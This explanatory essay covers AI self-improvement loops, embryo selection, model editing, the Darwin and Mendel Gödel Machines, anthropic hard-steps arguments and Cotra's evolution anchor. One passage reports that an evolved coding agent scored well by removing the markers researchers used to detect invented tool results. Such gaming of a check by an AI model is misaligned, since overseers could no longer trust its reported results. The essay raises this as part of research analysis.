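The first two steps do show that such a machine could improve on human designs. They don't show how large the improvements would be or how long they would continue. Yudkowsky later treated this as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence. Suppose the first round of redesign brings a gain *g*, and each later round brings *r* times the gain of the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain is limited, however many rounds there are:

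$$g + rg + r^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

If *r* is 0.5, an endless series of redesigns produces only twice as much improvement as the first one. If *r* is 1 or more, the total improvement has no limit.

The pace also depends on how long each round takes. If the first round takes time *T* and each later round takes *q* times as long as the one before, with *q* below 1, the total time stays under *T*/(1 − *q*) however many rounds there are. With a first round of one year and *q* = 0.8, the limit is five years. Smarter AI designers might work faster and so push *q* below 1, at least until the time needed to train models or build chips keeps rounds from getting any shorter. In human genetic engineering, *q* stays close to 1 because smarter parents don't have children who grow up much faster.

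### Could people start the loop first?

*Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, a forum essay that its author calls speculative and probably wrong, suggests that gene editing is about as close as an organism can get to editing its own source code. If useful gene editing arrived well before human-level AI, people might start improving themselves before AI does and stay ahead of it.

The essay raises most of the main objections. A person takes at least twelve years to grow up, while a new generation of AI might take weeks or months to develop. Biologists may learn to make precise edits long before they know which edits would raise intelligence. The edits might also change people's values, in which case the danger would come from the edited people instead of from machines.

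One reader thought the twelve years ruled out a fast takeoff. Another pointed out that even a cohort of brilliant children would be tiny compared with a workforce of billions, which already includes many extraordinary people. Parents would also adopt a risky technology slowly, and IVF still accounts for only a few percent of births in rich countries, so the effects would spread over decades.

A third reader compared genetics to an awkward programming language. Changing a few words in an office program's menus is easy, but writing a new chess program is easier than turning the office program into one. Similarly, small changes to a human being may be feasible through genes, but a radical redesign would be easier in software. Software developers can also discard thousands of failed attempts, which would be unacceptable in genetic engineering because each failure could be a damaged child.

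Another essay, *The biological intelligence explosion*, proposes avoiding the wait by editing adults. Researchers would alter dozens or hundreds of genes in their own brains, then use their improved minds to find the next set of edits. At present, doctors can't deliver edits to every cell, the immune system attacks the viruses that carry them, and the editing tools sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place. Many genes that influence intelligence probably have much of their effect while the brain is growing, so changing them in an adult might achieve little.

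The essay argues that human brains still have a lot of room for improvement because they evolved when food was scarce. A modern person could easily eat enough to fuel a brain that used ten times as much energy. A reader replied that the limit is blood flow rather than food. Blood leaving the brain has already given up much of its oxygen, so such a brain would need about ten times the blood flow, more than a resting heart pumps to the entire body. The author conceded that this might be a problem.

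Readers of both essays expected slightly enhanced people to decide that building an AI was easier than continuing with biological enhancement. If those readers were right, the human loop would run for a round or two and then start the machine loop, much as Good had imagined.

### The two loops, step by step

An AI can change the code around its model without changing the model, or it can help change the model itself. The table compares both kinds of self-modification with human genetic engineering.

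| | Human genome | Code around a fixed model | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the edit | Scientists, who may themselves be products of earlier edits | The AI system | Developers, with growing help from AI |
| What they edit | DNA that guides the growth of a brain | Instructions, tools and working procedures | Weights, or the code and data used to train a successor |
| How they test it | Wait for the child to grow up, or trust a genetic prediction | Run the new version on a set of tasks | Run the new model on many sets of tasks |
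| Time per generation | 20 years or more | Hours | Hours for a small edit, months for a new model |
| Can they change a living individual? | Only some cells, with difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Can they undo a bad edit? | Not in someone already born with it | Yes, by restoring the old files | Yes, if they kept the old weights |

The last row needs a qualification because restoring old files undoes an edit to the system, but not anything the edited system has already done in the world.

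In the first column, nobody really edits themselves, because scientists edit an embryo that becomes someone else. An AI that trains a successor is in a parent's position, and Good's question of whether it would want to be replaced applies to it.

### What embryo selection can deliver

Choosing among embryos is much closer to practice than editing them. Couples who use IVF often have several embryos, and a laboratory can read each one's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of a very large number of DNA variants. If the predicted IQs of the embryos have a standard deviation of σ points, choosing the highest of *n* gives an average gain of

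$$\text{gain} = \sigma \times e_n$$

where *eₙ* is how far the largest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean, on average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos. This gives an expected gain of 4.2 points from selecting the better of two embryos, 11.5 from the best of ten and 18.8 from the best of a hundred. They estimated that choosing the best of ten for five generations would add at most 65 points. They expected selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

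The true value of σ depends on how well the score predicts IQ. If the score accounts for a share *R*² of the variation in the population, and the scores of siblings vary half as much as those of unrelated people, then

$$\sigma = 15\sqrt{R^2/2}$$

because the standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. Later estimates used lower values than Shulman and Bostrom did. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the upper limit at 9 points for the best of ten, assuming that common DNA variants account for 33% of the variation. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* put it at about 6 points, or ten months of schooling for parents who select for education instead.

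| Predictor | σ | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 7.5 | 11.5 points |
| Upper limit in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | about 6 | about 9 points |
| Upper limit in *Science fictions* | about 4 | about 6 points |
| An existing predictor that accounts for 4.9% of variation | 2.3 | about 3.6 points |

Some companies now claim their scores are accurate enough to give about 7 points by the same formula. Outsiders can't easily check such claims. A critique in Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before parents use it, and that companies have little obligation to disclose the studies behind their services.

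Selection would become much more powerful if laboratories could turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm. They could then choose the best embryos, grow eggs and sperm from their cells, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. This process, which Shulman described in 2009, is called iterated embryo selection. It would fit several generations into a few years without anyone being born in between. According to the EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expects the first birth from lab-grown eggs or sperm by 2033. In surveys, only 13% to 28% of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence, although approval of IVF rose sharply after the first IVF baby was born.

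Even the first children engineered with the technique would not be doing research until the 2050s. AI developers work on a shorter timescale. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) in October 2024 and followed it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the end of September 2025, when a child conceived on the day of the first release would have been less than three months old.

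### One change, many effects

The most informative similarity between genomes and networks concerns the side effects of changing them. Biologists call a trait polygenic when many genes contribute to it, and a gene pleiotropic when it affects many traits. Intelligence is highly polygenic, and many of the genes involved also do other jobs in the body. A reader of the first essay commented that it is therefore unlikely that intelligence can be genetically changed without affecting anything else. Another reader answered that Einstein and von Neumann seemed fairly normal, but their examples are weak evidence about people whose intelligence is far outside the existing range.

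Networks have the same property, and for a simple model of one layer it follows from the arithmetic. The layer multiplies a list of numbers **k**, which might represent "the Eiffel Tower", by a table of weights *W*. The result, *W***k**, might represent "Paris". Suppose an editor wants the input **k**\* to give a new result **v**\*, such as "Rome". The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

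$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}^* - W\mathbf{k}^*)\,\mathbf{k}^{*\top}}{\mathbf{k}^{*\top}\mathbf{k}^*}$$

The result for any other input **k** then changes by

$$(\mathbf{v}^* - W\mathbf{k}^*) \times \frac{\mathbf{k}^{*}\cdot\mathbf{k}}{\mathbf{k}^{*}\cdot\mathbf{k}^*}$$

The fraction measures how much the two inputs overlap. An input with an overlap of one tenth gets a tenth of the change, and only inputs with no overlap are unaffected. A large model stores far more facts than a layer has separate directions to store them in, so some overlap is unavoidable. Side effects also add up. If a thousand edits each disturb the same unrelated fact by a tenth of a full change, in random directions, the total disturbance is about √1000 × 0.1, or about three times a full change.

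In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a refined version of this method to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, choosing the change to the weights that would least disturb typical inputs. Methods of this kind scored very well on early tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues showed that these tests were too easy, mainly because they fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded. When the model had to answer on its own, the success rate fell from 96.8% to 38.5%. After a thousand edits in a row, the methods failed drastically.

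Edits to a model's character have side effects too. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery and malice. Pushing the activity away from such a direction while the model ran weakened the trait, but it could also lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge. The researchers did less damage by pushing the model *towards* the bad trait while training it on harmful examples, then stopping the push when training ended. Because the push already produced the trait, training didn't have to change the weights to produce it. The researchers compared this method to a vaccine.

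Breeders who select for one trait also change others that share its genes. Traits in AI systems can change together too, as when subliminal learning passed on a preference for green along with one for emerald. Emergent misalignment is the most worrying side effect of this kind.

Developers have a large advantage over geneticists in dealing with side effects. They can make a thousand copies of a model, edit each one differently, test them all in a day and delete the failures. However, the tests may miss some side effects, such as a slightly greater willingness to deceive.

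### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Almost no useful change to a real AI system comes with such a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a trial. Their system starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The agent edits this code, while the model stays fixed. The procedure is as follows:

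1. Test the starting agent and put it in an archive.
2. Choose one or more agents from the archive as parents.
3. Have a separate model read the records of a task that the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
4. Have the parent make this improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
5. Test the child on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
6. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise discard it.
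7. Return to step 2.

Parents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, but so are those with few children. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. This lets it return to neglected lines that may produce better agents later. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

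The researchers ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with parts of the procedure removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39% | 28% |
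| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The score on all the Polyglot tasks rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing and editing part of a file instead of the whole file, and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

The fourth row matters most for Good's argument because the editor in that version never improves. That version still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary trial and error, and roughly a third to two-fifths came from better agents making the later edits. The version without the archive made almost no progress.

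Only about half of the child agents could still edit code, so harmful changes were common, as they are among mutations. The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, which averages to one new agent every four hours at $275 each.

The improvements carried over partly to a different model. When the researchers replaced the original model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code raised Claude's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, code evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

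A system that keeps whatever passes a test may also learn to cheat on the test. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to evolve agents that would stop inventing the results of tools they had not used. One agent scored well by removing the markers the researchers used to detect invented results.

### Mendel's turn

Several groups have since improved the method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, as breeders rate a bull by its offspring.

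*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest successor so far. In the original system, each edit responds to one agent's failure on one task, and it is hard to tell from a single failure which part of the code caused it. The new system also lets an agent compare its own attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. The second comparison is the closest thing to mating, although the agent copies no code from the other lineage and has to work out for itself what to imitate.

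Comparing failures helps narrow down which part of the code is at fault. Suppose each task needs five parts of the code to work, and two tasks have one part in common. After one task fails, any of its five parts could be at fault. If both fail because of a single fault, it must be in the shared part. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely in a simplified model where each part is either right or wrong. They acknowledge that real code is messier.

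They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and gave their system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine the same number of edits and tests.

| | Start | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |

The difference on Polyglot is large, but on SWE-bench the new system beat its rival by only three tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. Code evolved on Polyglot also raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder, unseen test, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the rival's code lowered it slightly.

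The starting scores may be a better guide to the pace of progress than the final ones. Before any changes to its code, the newer model solved 68% of its SWE-bench tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, using an older model, reached 50% after 80 rounds of self-editing over two weeks. The comparison is rough because the starting code and number of tasks differed, but better models seem to have raised scores more than self-editing did.

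### Improving the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve, and agents can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable too. The researchers first let the system practise on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot. While practising, the system added to itself a memory for past experiments and a way to track which changes had worked.

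The researchers then froze the improving part and gave it 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver had a median score of 0, while the practised improver reached 0.62 from the same starting agent. This is good evidence that a system can learn to improve things in general, although part of the gain came from learning to give answers in the required format, which the starting agent could not do.

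The advantage did not last when the researchers let the improver keep changing for 200 rounds. The practised system reached 0.64 and the unpractised one 0.61, a difference that could be chance. Practice gave the system a faster start but did not clearly raise the level at which progress slowed. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

Such loops are also still rare. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) surveys AI agents that act in virtual and physical worlds, and counts a system as recursively self-improving only if its changes also affect the process that produces further changes. Most of the systems it reviews improve themselves, but few meet this definition.

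### What each kind of edit implies for forecasts

Liu and colleagues call an agent's code its genotype, but since the model stays fixed, the code is more like a person's tools and working habits. Better habits can make someone far more productive without changing what they can understand. The closest counterpart to editing a genome is changing the code and data used to train a new model, because the results appear only after the new model has developed through training. Changing the weights of a finished model is more like brain surgery.

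Editing the code around a model is fast and cheap, so forecasters should expect people and AI systems to find most of the easy improvements soon after each model appears. The model's abilities limit these improvements, which can be hard to distinguish from the gains from spending more on computing. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study which found that, with equal budgets, automatic evolution of this code does not consistently beat letting the model do more work on each task. *Dalek* also describes an earlier system, STOP, which repeatedly improved its own improving program. Its average performance rose when it ran on GPT-4 and fell when it ran on weaker models. Whether such a loop improves performance therefore depends partly on the model inside it, so a loop that fails now may work with a later model.

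Small edits to weights are almost as fast, but their side effects accumulate. These edits are useful for correcting a model but seem like a poor way to make one much more intelligent.

Training successors could change a system the most, since it changes what the model can do, but it is slow and expensive. Olmo 3 took 56 days and $2.75 million to train. At that rate, trying 80 versions one after another, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its code, would take about twelve years and cost $220 million. Researchers can test many ideas on much smaller models first, though some that work on a small model fail on a large one. As a middle course, *HELIX* (2026) proposes a loop that changes a model and the code around it together, in limited steps that people can inspect.

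Gene editing and embryo selection should hardly affect forecasts of AI before the 2050s. Fast self-editing by AI is weak evidence of an approaching intelligence explosion if each new model improves in one burst and then levels off. Stronger evidence would be a series of models in which each one, given the same computing power as its predecessor, designed a successor that was a bigger improvement or arrived sooner.

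## What evolution shows about how hard intelligence is to make

A loop of self-improvement can start only after people have built a machine that is good at designing AI. Some writers argued from evolution that people could build such a machine, long before it looked likely. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human intelligence, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. This argument is about how hard intelligence is to make, and it could be right even if natural selection is a poor model of training.

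### Possible, and possible soon

In 1976 Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. He thought animal intelligence should likewise give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument in steps:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
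2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore there will be AI before long, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it gets in the way.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He thought human-level AI before 2100 was more likely than not, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Step 1 is enough to show that intelligence is possible to make, since a physical process made it at least once, but not how soon engineers could do the same. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. The "before long" in the conclusion depends entirely on step 2, which is plausible only if evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Chalmers noticed this and suggested adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily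 lucky would have to reject step 1.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two ways of defending step 2. The first is that a problem solved by blind search can't be extremely hard for engineers. This relies on optimism about engineers that evidence from evolution can't justify. Someone with enough of that optimism wouldn't need the argument from evolution, because very clever engineers could also solve problems that blind search can't. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on a fast enough computer, which takes less cleverness but an enormous amount of computing. Both defences fail if human intelligence was a fluke.

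### Two universes

The existence of people can't show that intelligence was likely to evolve. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask how likely that was. Every civilisation will therefore find that evolution produced its ancestors, whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life. In an "easy" universe, intelligence evolves on 500 of them, and in a "hard" universe on only one. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely then takes into account that they exist. What they should conclude depends on the rule they use:

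| Rule | Easy universe | Hard universe | Resulting chance of "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Earth as a planet picked at random | 50% chance of intelligence | 0.1% chance of intelligence | 99.8% |
| Self-Sampling Assumption | 100% of civilisations find that they evolved | 100% of civilisations find that they evolved | 50% |
| Self-Indication Assumption | 500 civilisations | 1 civilisation | 99.8% |

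Nobody picked Earth at random, although the natural reasoning in the top row treats it that way. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers, here all evolved civilisations. Every such civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so the finding is no evidence either way. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers like them it implies. This gives 500/501, the same answer as the top row.

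The evolutionary argument holds up under the Self-Indication Assumption, but the assumption has some strange consequences. Someone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the odds of intelligence evolving are better than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, even if all the other evidence favoured odds that low by a trillion trillion to one. If they give any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many people like them, they have to become certain of it. The assumption also doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would appear as late as ours, 4.5 billion years after their planet formed.

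Philosophers haven't settled which rule is right, so the most useful evidence is the kind that counts under the Self-Sampling Assumption too.

### Crows, octopuses and a worm

Whatever human intelligence required had to evolve in our ancestors, or in organisms they depended on, or nobody would be here to notice. This selection effect doesn't guarantee that similar abilities also evolved in other animals. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which people don't need. Suppose it evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth then multiplies the odds in favor of 100% by 100, with no correction needed for the selection effect.

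Several animals show that complex learning also evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses use tools and have good memories. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants seem comparable to the great apes in several abilities. The evolution of complex learning from a very simple nervous system was therefore probably not a fluke.

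*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) goes a little too far in describing these cases as unbiased evidence, because all these animals inherited some traits from the same worm. Eyes, for example, evolved separately many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins already present in a common ancestor. The worm's nervous system could have been a fluke that every later brain benefited from. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never be extended to human level, just as nobody could turn a chess program into a general intelligence.

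The evidence also extends only to the level of intelligence seen in crows and elephants, since no living species besides humans has reached human level. The absence of others is only weak evidence that the step from there to human intelligence was hard, because the first species to reach human level may prevent others from doing so. Humans have caused mass extinctions and occupied the niche of dominant tool-user.

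### Five locks and one hour

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that Earth is one of the rare places where it happened in time. People appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's life of ten billion years. Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should be close to the life of a star, and if it were much shorter, people should have appeared on a much younger Earth. He attributed the long time to one or two "hard steps", each of which would on average take longer than the time available.

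Robin Hanson explained the mathematics with an example about picking locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the three hardest would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Other people hear only about the successes. In one success, the three hard locks took 15, 17 and 19 minutes. These times don't show which lock was hardest, because anyone who got stuck on it ran out of time. They give some evidence of how many hard locks there were, because the time left at the end is typically about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

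With *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing by time *t* grows roughly as *tⁿ*. Among planets where intelligence evolves within the habitable period *T*, the share where it has evolved by time *t* is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

If Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, intelligence appeared 80% of the way through its habitable period. With two hard steps, 64% of the planets where intelligence evolves would have produced it this early, and with seven, 21%. With a hundred, only about two in ten billion would have. A handful of hard steps therefore fits the evidence, but a hard step at every stage of the brain's evolution does not. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

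The forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* suggests that there was no hard step between apes and people, because the change happened so fast. But a hard step can happen quickly after a long wait. If any large-brained animal could have taken this step, the wait began long before there were apes.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether there were any hard steps. It examines five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These arose about 840 million years apart on average, as the model predicts. Each seems to have happened only once, but that doesn't show they were improbable. The first success may have prevented later ones by using up the opportunity, or other successes may have left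 no trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthetic bacteria as permanent parts only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out early enough, we would not know that this had happened a second time.

Mills and colleagues also explain why humans evolved so late. Human life needs at least 53 to 59% of the present level of oxygen, which the air has reliably contained only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Humans could not have lived before then, however easily intelligence could evolve. Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model, but astronomers may be able to test it. According to the blog Centauri Dreams, if there are no hard steps, other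 planets should have the full range of atmospheres that Earth has had.

The oxygen record also limits how much luck the later stages can have involved. If the period when people could live on Earth began 400 million years ago and will last another billion years, we appeared 29% of the way through it. If intelligence required three hard steps within that period, only about 2% (0.29³) of the planets where it evolved would have produced it this early. With one hard step, the figure would be about 29%, so our timing would not be surprising.

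The later stages of evolution matter most for AI. Even if the origin of life was a one-in-a-trillion accident, engineers don't need to repeat it, because they already have electricity and computers. The selection effect therefore weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't refute it. Shulman and Bostrom reach the same conclusion.

### Counting the worms

The plan to rerun evolution can be turned into a number. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed. This "evolution anchor" was the largest of several biological yardsticks in her forecast of transformative AI. It assumes that the methods available in 2020 were about as efficient as natural selection. The calculation has two parts:

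$$\underbrace{10^{21} \text{ worms} \times 10^{4} \text{ FLOP per second}}_{10^{25} \text{ FLOP per second}} \times 10^{16} \text{ seconds} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

The time is the roughly 600 million years since the first neurons evolved. The worms are nematodes, most of them microscopic, and between 10²⁰ and 10²² are alive at any moment. The best-studied species has only about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra assumed 10,000 operations per second for each worm.

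She compared them with people, using a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a human brain. The last row of the table uses Shulman and Bostrom's figure for the human population before farming.

| | Alive at once | FLOP per second each | FLOP per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10²¹ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| People in 2020 | 7 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| People before farming | under 10⁷ | 10¹⁵ | under 10²² |

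The brains of people alive today perform nearly as much computation as the worms do, but the human population has been in the billions for only about two centuries. If the population had been ten million throughout the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, human brains would have performed about 10³⁵ FLOP in that time, a millionth of the total.

Insects may account for more of the computation than worms do. A fruit fly's brain has about 50 million synapses. If all 10¹⁹ insects had brains that size, and each synapse performed one operation per second, they would perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP per second, 50 times as much as the worms. Most insects probably have far smaller brains, so the true difference is likely smaller, and Cotra's estimate is uncertain by more than this difference in any case.

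Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012. They estimated that 10²⁵ neurons were alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects, and calculated that rerunning a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. (Their own inputs give a low end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest computer at the time ran at 10¹⁶, and they thought even another century of Moore's law would not be enough. With their least computationally demanding model of a neuron, at about one operation per second, the total is 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's figure.

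Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's report puts it at 10⁴¹. The larger figure may come from a different calculation. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* arrives at 10⁴⁵ by starting from the energy Earth can radiate and the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit, then reducing the result for various reasons. This figure is meant as a safe upper limit on the computation evolution could have done, not as an estimate of how much it did.

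Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a human brain or a human body, which lowered the bound to 6 × 10⁴⁰ or 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Both figures are slightly below Cotra's estimate. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the bound depends on how much energy one counts. All the sunlight that has reached Earth in 600 million years, used as efficiently as a brain uses energy, would power about 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

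### Is 10⁴¹ really enough?

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects to treating the evolution anchor as an upper limit on the computing needed to produce intelligence, because it covers the animals' neurons but not the world they lived in. A computer training a program to play Go has to keep track of the board as well as run the program. To rerun evolution, it would also have to simulate whatever the animals see, eat and run away from. Sempere doesn't know how much computing this would add. He estimates that running the game Minecraft takes about 500 billion FLOP per second, while simulating a realistic planet could take far more than any existing supercomputer can provide.

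Giving the simulated world as much computing as the nervous systems would only double the total. That extra 10²⁵ FLOP per second comes to about 20 billion per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough to run a copy of Minecraft for every five-by-five-metre patch. This seems ample for simulating an elephant's surroundings, but it leaves only 10,000 operations per second for each worm's, which wouldn't simulate much soil. The objection is serious if evolution has to start with realistic worms, and much less so if a simpler world will do. Shulman and Bostrom expect that an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature.

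The selection effect causes a different problem. If only one planet in a million gets from the first neurons to human intelligence, a faithful rerun would need about a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Nobody knows the real odds, so 10⁴¹ can't be a guaranteed limit. A reader of *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* pointed out that one long run may be much cheaper than many short ones. With *n* hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance of success by 2ⁿ. If the chance in the time Earth had was 10⁻²⁰, the run would have to be longer by a factor of about 10^(20/*n*):

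| Hard steps | How much longer | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ times | 10⁶¹ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ times | 10⁵¹ |
| 5 | 10,000 times | 10⁴⁵ |
| 10 | 100 times | 10⁴³ |

These corrections are probably too large, because Cotra's count starts with the first neurons. Any luck involved in the origin of life or of complex cells came earlier, and a simulation could start with those problems solved. Evidence from other animals suggests that evolution didn't need great luck to get from the first neurons to something like a crow, but this is less certain for the remaining steps to human intelligence.

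There are also good reasons to think 10⁴¹ is too high. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as immune systems. Many animals died for reasons unrelated to their abilities. Populations were as large as the food supply allowed, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could reduce the computing needed by many orders of magnitude by avoiding such waste, but couldn't say whether by 5, 10 or 25. Cotra thought there was about a 10% chance that transformative AI would need more computing than the anchor suggests, given the methods of 2020.

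### What AI has shown since

Developers built very capable AI without rerunning evolution. The main pretraining run of Olmo 3 used about 10²⁴ FLOP, which by Cotra's estimate the world's worms perform in a tenth of a second. A run a thousand times larger would match less than two minutes of their activity. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so at least some of the abilities that people most associate with human intelligence took a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used. For those abilities, we no longer need evidence from birds or octopuses to show that engineers can produce them. The progress that Moravec expected in "short order" took about fifty years.

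These results are much weaker evidence of how hard it is to produce intelligence from nothing. Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolved over 600 million years, so the models' developers started with much of what evolution had produced. An AI that became intelligent in a simulated world, without human text, would be a fairer comparison, but the leading models aren't made that way. The successes also don't show whether intelligence is common on other planets or whether people were a fluke.

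It is also unclear how much of evolution's work the text can replace. Cotra designed the evolution anchor for cases where AI needs an ability that natural selection took a very long time to produce, such as learning from very few examples. Language models can do some of this within a conversation, but to gain that ability they need thousands of times as much language as a child does. If larger models or better training methods close that gap, the amount of computation evolution used will not matter for building AI. If they don't, developers may have to search for better ways of learning, and how lucky evolution was will matter again.

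## The Biological Anchors forecast and how it turned out

The evolution anchor was the most extreme part of a larger forecast by Ajeya Cotra, usually called Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to produce a human-like mind, and when an AI developer could afford that much. A simpler version of this method had given a wrong date thirty years earlier.

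### Moravec's date

In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain computes at about 10¹³ FLOP per second. Extending the trend in computer speed to that figure, he predicted human-level AI by 2010. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explainer by Scott Alexander, points out that the hardware part of this forecast was excellent. In 2008, computers reached the speed Moravec had projected for 2010. Cotra later used an estimate for the brain a hundred times higher than his, but at the pace of hardware progress at the time, the higher figure would have delayed his forecast by only a few years, and human-level AI still didn't arrive.

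Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a mind but not the far larger amount needed to train one. The kind of computer that can run GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have needed decades or centuries to train it.

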